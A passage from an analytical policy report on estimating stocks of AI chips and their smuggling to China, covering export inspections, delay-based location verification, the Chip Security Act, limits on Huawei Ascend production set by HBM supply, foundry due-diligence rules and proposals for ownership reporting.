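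The Super Micro allegations suggest that inspectors may also mistake substitutes for the real chips. If they recognise only half of the substitutes they see, the limit from 300 clean checks doubles to 2%, and if they recognise none, the checks set no limit. Inspectors should therefore switch on the selected machines and confirm each chip's identity electronically, which would expose non-working substitutes however convincing they looked.

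A random sample of exports also cannot include chips that leave the United States after what looks like a domestic sale, because those chips never appear on a list of exports. In a Florida case, American prosecutors allege that a real estate company acted as the buyer for chips bound for China. To cover such cases, Nvidia and the server makers would have to supply serial numbers for domestic sales too.

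BIS can use the same inspections to catch smugglers and measure smuggling. Suppose high-risk buyers have 100,000 chips and ordinary buyers have 900,000. Inspectors check 100 random chips from the high-risk group and find 20 missing, then check 200 from the ordinary group and find none missing. The estimate is about 20,000 missing chips among high-risk buyers, with a 90% range of 14,000 to 28,000, and no more than 13,500 among ordinary buyers. Applying the high-risk group's 20% rate to all one million chips would have given 200,000. The method works only if BIS decides which buyers are high-risk before the visits, chooses chips at random within each group, and publishes the checks that found nothing missing as well as those that did.

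### Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

Location verification could check far more chips than inspectors can visit. The manufacturer stores a private key, which is a secret number, inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. A server at a known location sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs that number with its private key, and the server checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that the response came from that particular chip. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old response.

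The server also measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ signal speed × (total delay − signing time) ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. The division by two accounts for the signal's return journey.

| Delay after subtracting signing time | Furthest the chip can be, through fibre | Furthest under any conditions |
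|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 13 milliseconds | 1,300 km | 1,950 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |

Suppose a chip's owner declares that it is in Johor, just across the water from Singapore. Mainland China and Hainan are roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so if the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in either place. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in China or in Johor on a congested network. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes much of the delay from congestion, and testing from servers in several cities narrows the area further.

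Cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay, so the method is accurate to tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen, the mainland city next to it. Each millisecond of uncertainty about the signing time adds 100 to 150 km to the error.

A smuggler can make a chip seem further from the server by delaying its replies, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the key out of the chip or taking control of the software that signs its replies. A relay computer in Johor would not help, because it has no key and must wait for an answer from China. How difficult the two attacks are depends on the chip's design, and an estimator should not put much weight on the replies until independent engineers have tried both attacks.

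The method shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. A chip in Johor would send the same reply if a Chinese company were renting it.

### What a silent chip means

Some chips will not respond to a location check. They may have been smuggled to China, but they may also be in a warehouse, broken, switched off to save power, or on a network that the owner keeps separate from the internet for security. A failure to respond is stronger evidence of smuggling when chips that were not smuggled rarely fail to respond. Suppose that 5% of the chips sold to a country have been smuggled out and that none of these respond. If 2% of the remaining chips also fail to respond, a chip that does not respond has a 72% chance of having been smuggled. That chance falls to 34% if 10% of the remaining chips fail to respond.

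Inspectors could decide where to go based on which chips have stopped sending signals. A customer whose chips have all been silent for three months should get a visit before a customer with a few silent chips at each site. If owners reported storage and repairs in advance, fewer silent chips would be unexplained.

Chips that respond are more useful for estimating a national stock than chips that don't. If a manufacturer sold 1 million chips to buyers in Southeast Asia and 930,000 respond from there, at most 70,000 can be elsewhere, assuming the keys are secure. This upper limit on diversion doesn't depend on an assumed detection rate, which is the weakest part of current smuggling estimates. The responses would also show how many chips are working in each region, which sales records alone cannot.

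### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. Sellers could comply through location signals, facility inspections or company statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that, under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would decide which method to require.

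The choice of method would greatly affect how much anyone learns. Signals could cover nearly every new chip that is switched on. Inspections cover only a sample, but they can also find chips that send no signal. Company statements are the cheapest option and the least informative, since a smuggler's front company would sign one as readily as an honest buyer. Nvidia's changing account of Megaspeed shows that even a large seller's statements can be hard to interpret. Statements become more useful if they list serial numbers and the company risks a penalty when a random inspection contradicts them.

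Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the committee's version refers to "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The Super Micro case supports the objection, because the alleged preparations took place on the eve of the Commerce inspection and a surprise visit would have left no time for them.

The bill has advanced quickly since Huang's testimony. Republican leaders in the House released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, with new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirmed that the House's final version includes the Chip Security Act and said Congress was expected to pass it within days. It was not yet law on 9 December.

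In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association disputed that the technology is ready, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, had said privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

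Both sides could be right about different versions of the requirement. Estimating which region a new chip is in requires only a protected key, a network connection and a few servers. Continuously tracking every chip to a particular building, including old models and offline machines, would be far harder. The committee's version requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. That protects companies from impossible demands, but it could let the Commerce Department accept audits and statements instead if it judged that signals were not ready by then.

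The security dispute is about what else the channel for location checks could be used for. Software that answers outside servers gives hackers another way in, and customers may fear that a government will use it to switch their chips off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or remote shut-off functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued against adding them. A location check does not need the power to disable a chip or read its data, so the law could require location checks and forbid those powers. Buyers would still want outside experts to inspect the software.

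Location checks raise fewer privacy problems for individuals than for businesses, because these chips are in data centres and a delay measurement gives only a rough area. But the chips' regular replies would reveal how many chips a company runs, in which region and when it switches them on. That information would be valuable to competitors, and a foreign government might not want Washington to have it. The manufacturer could keep the detailed replies and give officials only regional totals and the serial numbers of chips that fail a check. Officials would then depend on the manufacturer's honesty, so an auditor would need access to a random sample of the raw data.

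### Chips already sold

Under the committee's version, the duty applies to a chip when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The Commerce Department has up to a year after enactment to impose the duty. It may therefore never apply to a chip that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stays with the same owner. Older chips may also lack a suitable protected key. Where a software update could add the function, the owner has to install it, and smugglers who have already moved chips to China will not do so.

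The uncovered share would shrink as the stock grew. If the number of chips in a country doubles every year and every new chip is covered, half of the stock is covered a year after the duty takes effect and seven-eighths after three years. Chips already in China would stay uncovered until they wore out. The duty would not make estimates of how many chips smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025 any more certain.

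Some people know where those chips are, including warehouse staff, shipping agents, data centre technicians and salespeople who saw orders that made no sense. A 2025 bill from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information about export violations. It is not among the three export control bills that The Business Times lists in the House's defence bill.

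US law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of an illegal export, so a $10 million shipment could bring a fine of $20 million and a reward of $2 million to $6 million. That would be more than most bribes and many years of a technician's salary. But a reward that depends on a fine is worth little when the exporter is a shell company with no money, so the scheme would work best against server makers and cloud companies with assets to lose. To learn about small dealers, the government would have to pay rewards from a general fund or guarantee a minimum reward.

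Rewards also attract false and trivial tips, and BIS has few people to investigate them. The most useful tips for estimating chip stocks would include serial numbers or shipping records that an investigator could check without trusting the informant. As with new prosecutions, a rise in reported cases after rewards began would not by itself mean that smuggling had increased. BIS could help outsiders interpret such a rise by publishing the number of tips it received and the year of each confirmed shipment.

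## Estimating the chips a country makes for itself

Licences, inspections and location checks all concern chips that cross a border. When a Chinese data centre buys an AI chip that Huawei designed and a Chinese foundry made, no exporter files a report and no foreign official may inspect the chip. (Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and China's leading one is SMIC.) Huawei doesn't publish how many of its chips are produced either, so outsiders have to infer the number from what goes into them.

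Estimates of domestic chip production differ widely even for past years. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put that year's Ascend shipments at 507,000 and expected 805,000 for 2025. Errors in these estimates matter more as production grows. ChinaTalk's count of China's stock included about 701,000 H100e of Ascends from all years, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make another 880,000 H100e in 2026 alone.

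### The scarcest input sets the limit

A foundry prints many processor dies on a silicon wafer, and some of them work. A packaging company then joins the working dies to stacks of HBM. Output depends on whichever part runs out first:

chips the processors allow = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

chips the memory allows = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

output = the smaller of the two × packaging yield

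Yield is the share of dies that work. Each Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, has two processor dies of about 400 mm². A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 complete dies of that size. Larger dies have lower yields because a single defect can ruin a whole die. If defects are scattered evenly, the yield is e^(−*d* × area), where *d* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield, which implies 12% for an 800 mm² die. At the same defect density, the formula gives 35% for the 950's dies and 18% for the 665 mm² dies of its predecessor, the 910C. That is probably why Huawei made the new dies smaller. Actual yields are secret, though Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC.

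Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If it uses 10,000 of these each month for Ascends, a 35% yield would give 6 million working dies over a year, or 3 million pairs. If packaging succeeds 80% of the time, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei could finish 2.4 million chips.

It doesn't have enough memory for that many. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 there will be enough Chinese-made HBM for about 240,000 of the 950DT chips, and enough newly smuggled HBM for another 80,000. HBM that Huawei acquired earlier is enough for 430,000 of the older 910Cs. Another 750,000 chips are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory similar to that in phones. The table combines these figures with several processor yields.

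| Processor yield | Chips the processors allow | Output with Chinese HBM only | Output with all HBM | Output with all memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 690,000 | 240,000 | 690,000 | 690,000 |
| 20% | 1.37 million | 240,000 | 750,000 | 1.37 million |
| 35% | 2.40 million | 240,000 | 750,000 | 1.50 million |
| 50% | 3.43 million | 240,000 | 750,000 | 1.50 million |

For simplicity, the table assumes every chip uses the 950's dies, although the 910C's dies are larger and TSMC made some of them. Raising the yield above about 22% adds no chips, while the choice of memory sources changes the output sixfold. In computing power, the results range from about 120,000 H100e to Epoch AI's 880,000, because a 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about three-quarters. An estimator should therefore spend much more time on memory than on SMIC's yield.

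### How firm the memory figures are

Even the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depend on several guesses. Epoch AI started from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would use 30,000 a month in 2026. It treated 30,000 as the rate for December and allowed five months to turn a wafer into part of a finished chip. This gave the equivalent of about 90,000 wafers, compared with 360,000 for a full year at the higher rate. Epoch AI then assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and everything from XMC, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT, for a total of about 76,500 wafers.

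A 950DT with four stacks of eight memory dies needs 32 dies, so 240,000 chips contain about 7.7 million dies, or 100 from each wafer. If a wafer has room for roughly 500 dies, about a fifth end up in finished chips. CXMT doesn't disclose the actual share. Huawei could make 120,000 chips with Chinese HBM if the share were 10%, or 480,000 if it were 40%.

The delay is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, counting from the start of the processor wafer, compared with three months at TSMC. If memory wafers also took eight months and CXMT expanded steadily, about 40% fewer memory wafers would be ready in time for chips finished in 2026.

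A more serious doubt is whether CXMT is producing much HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, and that Huawei was shipping HBM of its own without naming the source. If so, the 240,000 may be too high, or some of that memory may be foreign.

### Where SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI differ

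SemiAnalysis is more optimistic than most about China's capacity to make processors. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. But they expected it to finish only about 300,000, because CXMT would make only about 2 million HBM stacks. Like Epoch AI, they concluded that HBM limits production, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers.

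Their forecasts for 2026 still differ by a factor of five, with Patel and colleagues at 300,000 chips and Epoch AI at 1.5 million, mostly because of what they count besides Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling and expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI expects it to last into 2026. Patel and colleagues also considered slower memory unsuitable for serving leading language models on a large scale. Epoch AI includes the 950PR, which Huawei designed for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a prompt before writing its answer. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than writing the answer does. The 950PR therefore belongs in a count of computing power, but it would do little to relieve a shortage of chips for writing answers.

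Some published figures also look closer than they are because some count dies rather than chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies that year. At two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million.

China's official figure for AI computing power allows a rough test of the forecasts of Huawei's output. The figure rose by about 720,000 H100e between March and September 2026. Huawei would have supplied about 440,000 of that at the annual rate Epoch AI forecasts, but only a little over 110,000 at SemiAnalysis's. Few legal imports were arriving to make up the difference, so the official figure fits Epoch AI's forecast better, though not well enough to establish which forecast is right.

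Taking chips apart would be more conclusive. Engineers who bought a few dozen 950s from different sellers could identify the memory and perhaps its maker. They could also estimate the ratio of 950PRs to 950DTs, which would show how far Huawei relies on slower memory. An estimator would test whether HBM limits production by looking for leftover parts. Unused processor dies would mean that memory is short, while unused HBM would mean that SMIC is making too few dies.

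The latest evidence suggests a memory shortage. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Huawei asked prospective buyers of its coming Ascend 960DT chip to supply their own HBM. Huawei would have little reason to do this if it were short of processors instead. If buyers agree, estimating Huawei's output from its own memory supply will also become harder, because dozens of customers may be buying HBM separately.

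A national estimate also has to include Huawei's competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes a plan that depends on the same SMIC wafers and scarce HBM as Huawei's. Adding Cambricon's target to Huawei's would count some of the memory twice. It is safer to estimate the HBM available to the whole country and then divide it among the companies.

### What controls on memory and equipment reveal

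Export controls help with this estimate because some of the inputs are foreign. BIS announced restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung used the weeks in between to ship 7 million stacks, and China's purchases totaled 13 million. Most of these sales were legal, so Samsung should have records of them. After the deadline, Huawei could add to its stockpile only through smuggling.

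Epoch AI assumed that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million HBM stacks, or 10.4 million. It then subtracted about 7.6 million for 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight, including stacks lost to packaging failures. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, which gives the 430,000 in Epoch AI's forecast.

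A remainder like this is sensitive to small errors in the larger numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would fall from 280,000 to 150,000, and if it received 90%, the remainder would rise to 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten percentage points has about the same effect. Samsung's customer records could help pin down Huawei's share, but only if they show which buyers passed the memory on to Huawei.

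Smuggled HBM is harder to trace because it can arrive attached to other chips. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied non-working chips to China for the HBM attached to them. Epoch AI treats unusual jumps in the two companies' monthly revenue as sales of restricted memory at $15 per gigabyte. At $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent half as much HBM. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this trade had stopped, but Epoch AI still includes smuggled memory in 2026 and calls its estimate highly speculative. A customs rule requiring exporters to declare the memory attached to any chip, working or not, would directly address this smuggling method.

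Records of chipmaking equipment can also set an upper limit on production, because each machine can process only so many wafers a month. To make HBM, a factory etches vertical holes through the memory dies and fills them with copper. Suppose China had 20 machines for filling the holes, each able to process 1,000 wafers a month. CXMT could then make at most 20,000 wafers a month, even if it planned to make 30,000.

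Such a limit holds only if the list of machines is complete, and it isn't. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, and that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt matching controls six months after Washington or not at all. Epoch AI lists eight steps in stacking dies and finds that controls fully cover the equipment for only one, the step that fills the holes. They partly cover two others, including etching, where they restrict the American supplier Lam Research but not its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron. Chinese companies can freely import the equipment for the remaining five steps, so American licence records will not show how much of it they have.

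Suppliers' financial reports can fill some of the gap. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of machines for bonding dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. This suggests that Chinese companies are expanding their packaging capacity, but it doesn't show how much of that capacity they will use for AI chips.

Controls also encourage China to develop suppliers that foreign records do not cover. Huawei is building its own processor factories and has set up an equipment company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Epoch AI expects JHICC and Swaysure, two smaller Chinese memory companies, to produce meaningful amounts of HBM by 2030. An estimate based only on SMIC and CXMT will gradually become a lower limit unless it is updated to include these newer suppliers. Satellite images and construction permits can reveal a new factory but not its yield.

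### Orders placed abroad through proxies

Huawei also obtained processors from Taiwan after US rules barred it from ordering them. According to Patel and colleagues, it received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC. Epoch AI puts their value at roughly $500 million and names a Chinese company, Sophgo, as the intermediary. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed the rules.

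The two figures appear consistent. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, enough for about 4 million dies of the 910C's size. If 2.9 million worked, the yield was a little over 70%, which is plausible for such large dies at TSMC. A foundry's invoices can therefore show roughly how many chips a proxy obtained, even years later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to catch such orders earlier with its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). This rule presumes that advanced processors from a foundry are AI chips for data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless the foundry or packaging company shows otherwise. According to the Korean trade newspaper ETNews (2026), they could do so if the chip's designer was on BIS's approved list or qualified as "authorised", or if the foundry or one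 of 24 approved packaging companies verified that the chip had fewer transistors than a limit, normally 30 billion.

These routes leave different records. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that foundries serving authorised designers must make extra checks on those customers and report to BIS. The reports are quarterly, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. A chip that passed the transistor test could be exported without a licence, so BIS had less opportunity to examine the designer.

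The November 2026 rule closes both transistor routes to designers that are in China or certain other countries, or have a parent company there. It also closes them to designers in Malaysia and the four other countries that it treats as diversion risks. These designers can now overcome the presumption only through approved or authorised status. According to ETNews, the rule targets Chinese-funded front companies that split a design into pieces below the limit. At the density of SMIC's newest process, each of the 950's dies could have up to 45 billion transistors. Half a die would have fewer than 23 billion and could pass, and someone could join the halves later.

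BIS says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies using advanced factories in third countries. The main benefit for government estimators is that they can compare a designer's wafer orders with its product sales. A small company that orders 50,000 wafers but sells few chips under its own name is probably buying for someone else.

Front companies elsewhere can still use the transistor test, and a designer can hold authorised status before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has finished examining it. In April, BIS (2026) postponed the deadline for tighter conditions on that status from 13 April to 31 December. The records also depend on foundries doing the checks, and Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has called on BIS to make sure they do.

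Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its stockpile of TSMC dies by about June 2026. If engineers find TSMC dies in Ascend chips assembled in late 2027, either the stockpile was larger than estimated or a proxy is still ordering from TSMC.

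## Requiring chip owners at home to report

Washington cannot make Huawei disclose its output, but it could make American companies report the AI chips they own. Their reports would also help with estimates for China, because a chip in a Virginia data centre cannot also be in Shanghai. If an estimator subtracts the chips with known owners from all the chips that manufacturers have sold, any smuggled chips should be somewhere in what is left, the residual:

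residual = chips sold − chips with known owners

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make this subtraction with Epoch AI's data in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing international AI agreements. They give a world total of 20.2 million, of which 15.7 million have a named owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, Chinese buyers as a group own 1.12 million and everyone else owns 3.36 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are H100e. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e, and its figure for Google, 5 million H100e, is about a quarter of the world total only if that total is also in H100e. The total also measures sales rather than production, so it leaves out chips that manufacturers have made but not yet sold.

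If these figures are right, and if none of the chips with a named owner were diverted, smugglers cannot have taken more than 3.36 million H100e to China. That limit is about twice the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, so it does not narrow the estimate yet. Most of the 3.36 million probably belong to lawful owners. Epoch AI lists neoclouds (smaller, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI), projects supported by governments outside the United States, and businesses and laboratories that buy their own chips. Officials would have to identify the owners of about 1.8 million H100e to lower the limit to 1.6 million, the top of the smuggling range, and the owners of 2.7 million, or 80% of the total, to lower it to the median of 660,000. Tesla disclosed that it had 120,000 H100e in September 2025, which is less than 4% of the 3.36 million.

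### A small error in a large count

The residual is the difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to errors in either. A 2% error in the 15.7 million figure is 314,000 H100e, almost half the median estimate for smuggling.

An error that small would be a good result for the current method, because nobody has counted these chips. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue and Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data centre sales. It divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, then allows for large buyers paying less per chip. If large buyers account for a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys

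(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* at 50%, the result is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount. If the largest buyers own 8 million H100e of Nvidia chips, the choice of discount moves more than 200,000 H100e into or out of the residual.

Imprecise wording can leave a large amount of computing power uncertain. Epoch AI has described the share of world computing power owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle as over 70% in one article and about two-thirds in another. The articles may refer to different dates, but on a total of 20.2 million H100e, the two figures differ by almost 700,000.

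Other errors arise when chips change hands or stop working.

| Source of error | Example | Size (H100e) | Effect on the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales estimate too low | Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwells sold by October 2025; Nvidia gives 3 million | 1.15 million | Too small |
| Chips in transit | Chips take five weeks to appear in owners' records, at the 2025 rate of sales | 1 million | Too large |
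| Scrapping | Owners leave out the 2% of their chips that they have scrapped | 310,000 | Too large |
| Resale | A cloud company sells 100,000 H100s, but records still show it as the owner | 100,000 | Too small |
| Double counting | Two partners in a joint venture both report its 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | Too small |

Although the last three examples are hypothetical, the problems do occur. Epoch AI does not model retirements, and xAI shares ownership of one of its two main data centres with outside investors. Part of the Blackwell gap may also come from an error in dividing revenue between chip generations, because Epoch AI's model gives 300,000 more H100s and H200s than Nvidia's round figure of 4 million.

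Reports from owners alone could make the residual less accurate. Epoch AI currently bases its ownership figures on its sales figures, so if it underestimates Blackwell sales, it also underestimates what known owners hold, and most of the error cancels out. If owners reported their true holdings while the sales total still came from the model, underestimating sales by 1.15 million H100e would make the residual too small by the full 1.15 million, and officials might conclude that there had been little smuggling. Manufacturers therefore have to report as well.

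Reports should include unsold chips. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's total excludes. Companies normally value inventory at cost, and Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If finished B200s made up a tenth of the inventory's value, there would be about 330,000 of them, or 820,000 H100e. Epoch AI adjusts for inventory when it estimates how many parts chipmakers use, but not in its ownership figures.

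Some large uncertainties cancel out when an estimator subtracts known owners' chips from the world total. Epoch AI's range for TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself, is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, slightly wider than its range for smuggling. But Google owned essentially all of its TPUs through 2025, so any error changes the world total and the known owners' total by the same amount. Doing the subtraction separately for each chip model can keep such errors out of the estimates for the Nvidia chips that smugglers want.

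### Who should report, and what

Several kinds of company know part of a chip's history.

| Who reports | What the company knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | Every chip made and its first buyer | Where the chip went next |
| Server maker or distributor | Which chips are in which server, and who bought it | Later resale |
| Owner | Chips it holds, has sold or has scrapped | Nothing important, but it may have a reason to lie |
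| Data centre operator | Which customers have equipment in the building | What is inside customers' locked cabinets |

Reporting would be most useful if manufacturers and owners both provided serial numbers. Manufacturers would list every chip and its first buyer, and owners would list the chips they hold and those they have sold or scrapped. By matching the two lists, officials could identify chips reported twice by different partners and avoid mistaking scrapped chips for missing ones. They could then investigate each chip that remained unaccounted for, whereas totals would show only how many there were.

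Suppose manufacturers list 10 million chips and owners account for 9.5 million. Investigators pick 300 of the other 500,000 at random and trace each through sellers' invoices. They find that 240 have lawful owners who reported late or did not have to report, and they cannot trace the other 60. That implies about 100,000 untraceable chips, with a 90% range of roughly 80,000 to 120,000. Not all of these would be in China, but the result would put a far tighter limit on the number of smuggled chips than any current estimate does. The investigators would need help from foreign sellers and governments, because many of the 500,000 chips would be abroad.

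The rule should cover chips that companies make for their own use as well as those they sell. For the American stock, Google's TPUs matter as much as Nvidia's chips. The rule should also name smaller product lines, such as Meta's and Microsoft's own chips and those of the start-up Cerebras. Epoch AI leaves these out and thinks they probably amount to less than 10% of the world stock, which could still be nearly 2 million H100e.

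A high reporting threshold would cover the companies with the largest holdings but not the owners that estimators know least about. Reports from the five largest American owners would remove most of the error in the traced part, but the residual consists largely of smaller owners. Lowering the threshold would add many respondents. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW. These counts include data centres without AI chips, so the number of companies that would have to report is lower.

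One compromise is to require reports from any company that owns at least 1,000 H100e across all its sites. If 300 companies below that level averaged 500 each, the count would miss 150,000 H100e. Sellers' reports could cover most of these, so small owners would not need to file anything.

Having everyone count on the same date matters more than counting often. Companies sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, or about 190,000 a week. If manufacturers count at the end of December and owners count a week later, the totals could be off by about a week's sales. An annual count on a single date would be enough for a national total if companies also reported large sales and disposals as they happened.

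Reports should include the site of each group of chips, because ownership data give little information about location. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the world stock through its survey of large data centres, though 78% has a named owner. Auditors could then check randomly chosen serial numbers at each site, as inspectors would for exports.

### Executive Order 14110 and the BIS proposal

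The United States came close to requiring reports of this kind. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing or planning powerful AI models, and in September it proposed making the reports quarterly.

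The proposal covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and had connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. It excluded the doubled speeds Nvidia advertises for calculations with many zeros, but did not specify how many bits each operation should use.

| Length of operation | H100s that reach the threshold | B300s that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
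| 16 bits | 101,000 | 40,000 |
| 8 bits | 50,500 | 20,000 |
| 4 bits | No faster than at 8 bits | 6,700 |

The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using a chip's fastest mode, but a company could argue that it trains models at 16 bits and is therefore exempt. For an owner of B300s, measuring at 16 bits would raise the number of chips needed to reach the threshold sixfold. BIS could have avoided the problem by using total processing performance, which its export rules already define.

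Even with the precision settled, a reporting threshold applied to each cluster separately would have missed many chips. The cloud company CoreWeave had about 250,000 chips in 32 data centres at the end of 2024, according to its stock market filing. If it had spread them evenly, each site would have had fewer than 8,000, and the company might have had nothing to report. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its thresholds for models and clusters.

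The proposed reports also would have covered AI models more than chips. A company would first tell BIS about its relevant activities in the quarter and its plans for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to reply. BIS listed training, security, ownership of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and safety tests as topics. It could have added questions about chips, but the proposed text did not require a count. The text also applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which might have left out clusters a company already had. Estimators most need data on those existing clusters, because new purchases do not show how large the stock was to begin with.

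On the other hand, the proposal's definition of a US person included American companies' foreign branches, so it would have covered some chips in places such as Malaysia that a count limited to American territory would miss.

BIS never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). His administration regarded it as a burden on AI companies. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left in place the Defense Production Act, the law BIS had relied on. That law lets the president require information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

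### What energy reports show

The EU already requires data centres to report, though mainly on energy. Since 2024, its rules have applied to sites whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kW. Operators report annually on measures including energy and water use, floor area and waste heat. The 500 kW threshold is enough to power about 340 H100s, at the 1.47 kW per H100 that Epoch AI derives from CoreWeave's figures. The American proposal would have applied only to much larger clusters, starting at roughly 75 to 150 MW, or 150 to 300 times the EU threshold.

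The EU form has no question about how many AI chips a site has. It covers server capacity, but uses a test designed for general-purpose processors. Officials publish only combined figures and keep each site's details confidential. Compliance in the first round was also patchy, which shows that a low threshold does not by itself produce a complete count.

An analyst can estimate how many chips a company has from its power capacity if the equipment is known. CoreWeave reported 850 MW of active capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplied this by 864 H100e per megawatt, its estimate for a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, and got 734,000 H100e. A more detailed model based on CoreWeave's purchases over time gave 781,000, which is 6% higher.

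Converting power to chip counts works less well for a site whose contents are unknown. A megawatt supports about 680 H100s, or about 480 B200s, which count as 1,200 H100e, but the site may contain no AI chips at all. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which identified 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated capacity of 10,275 MW. That much power could run 7 million H100s, and mining creates the same steady demand as an AI data centre. The EIA's regular statistics are even less specific, because they place data centres in the same commercial category as shops and offices.

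In early 2024, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) began a mandatory emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners. A mining company and a trade association sued, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public comment. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA agreed to stop it and destroy the answers it had received. A chip survey that skipped public comment could fail for the same reason, even if the government had the power to conduct it.

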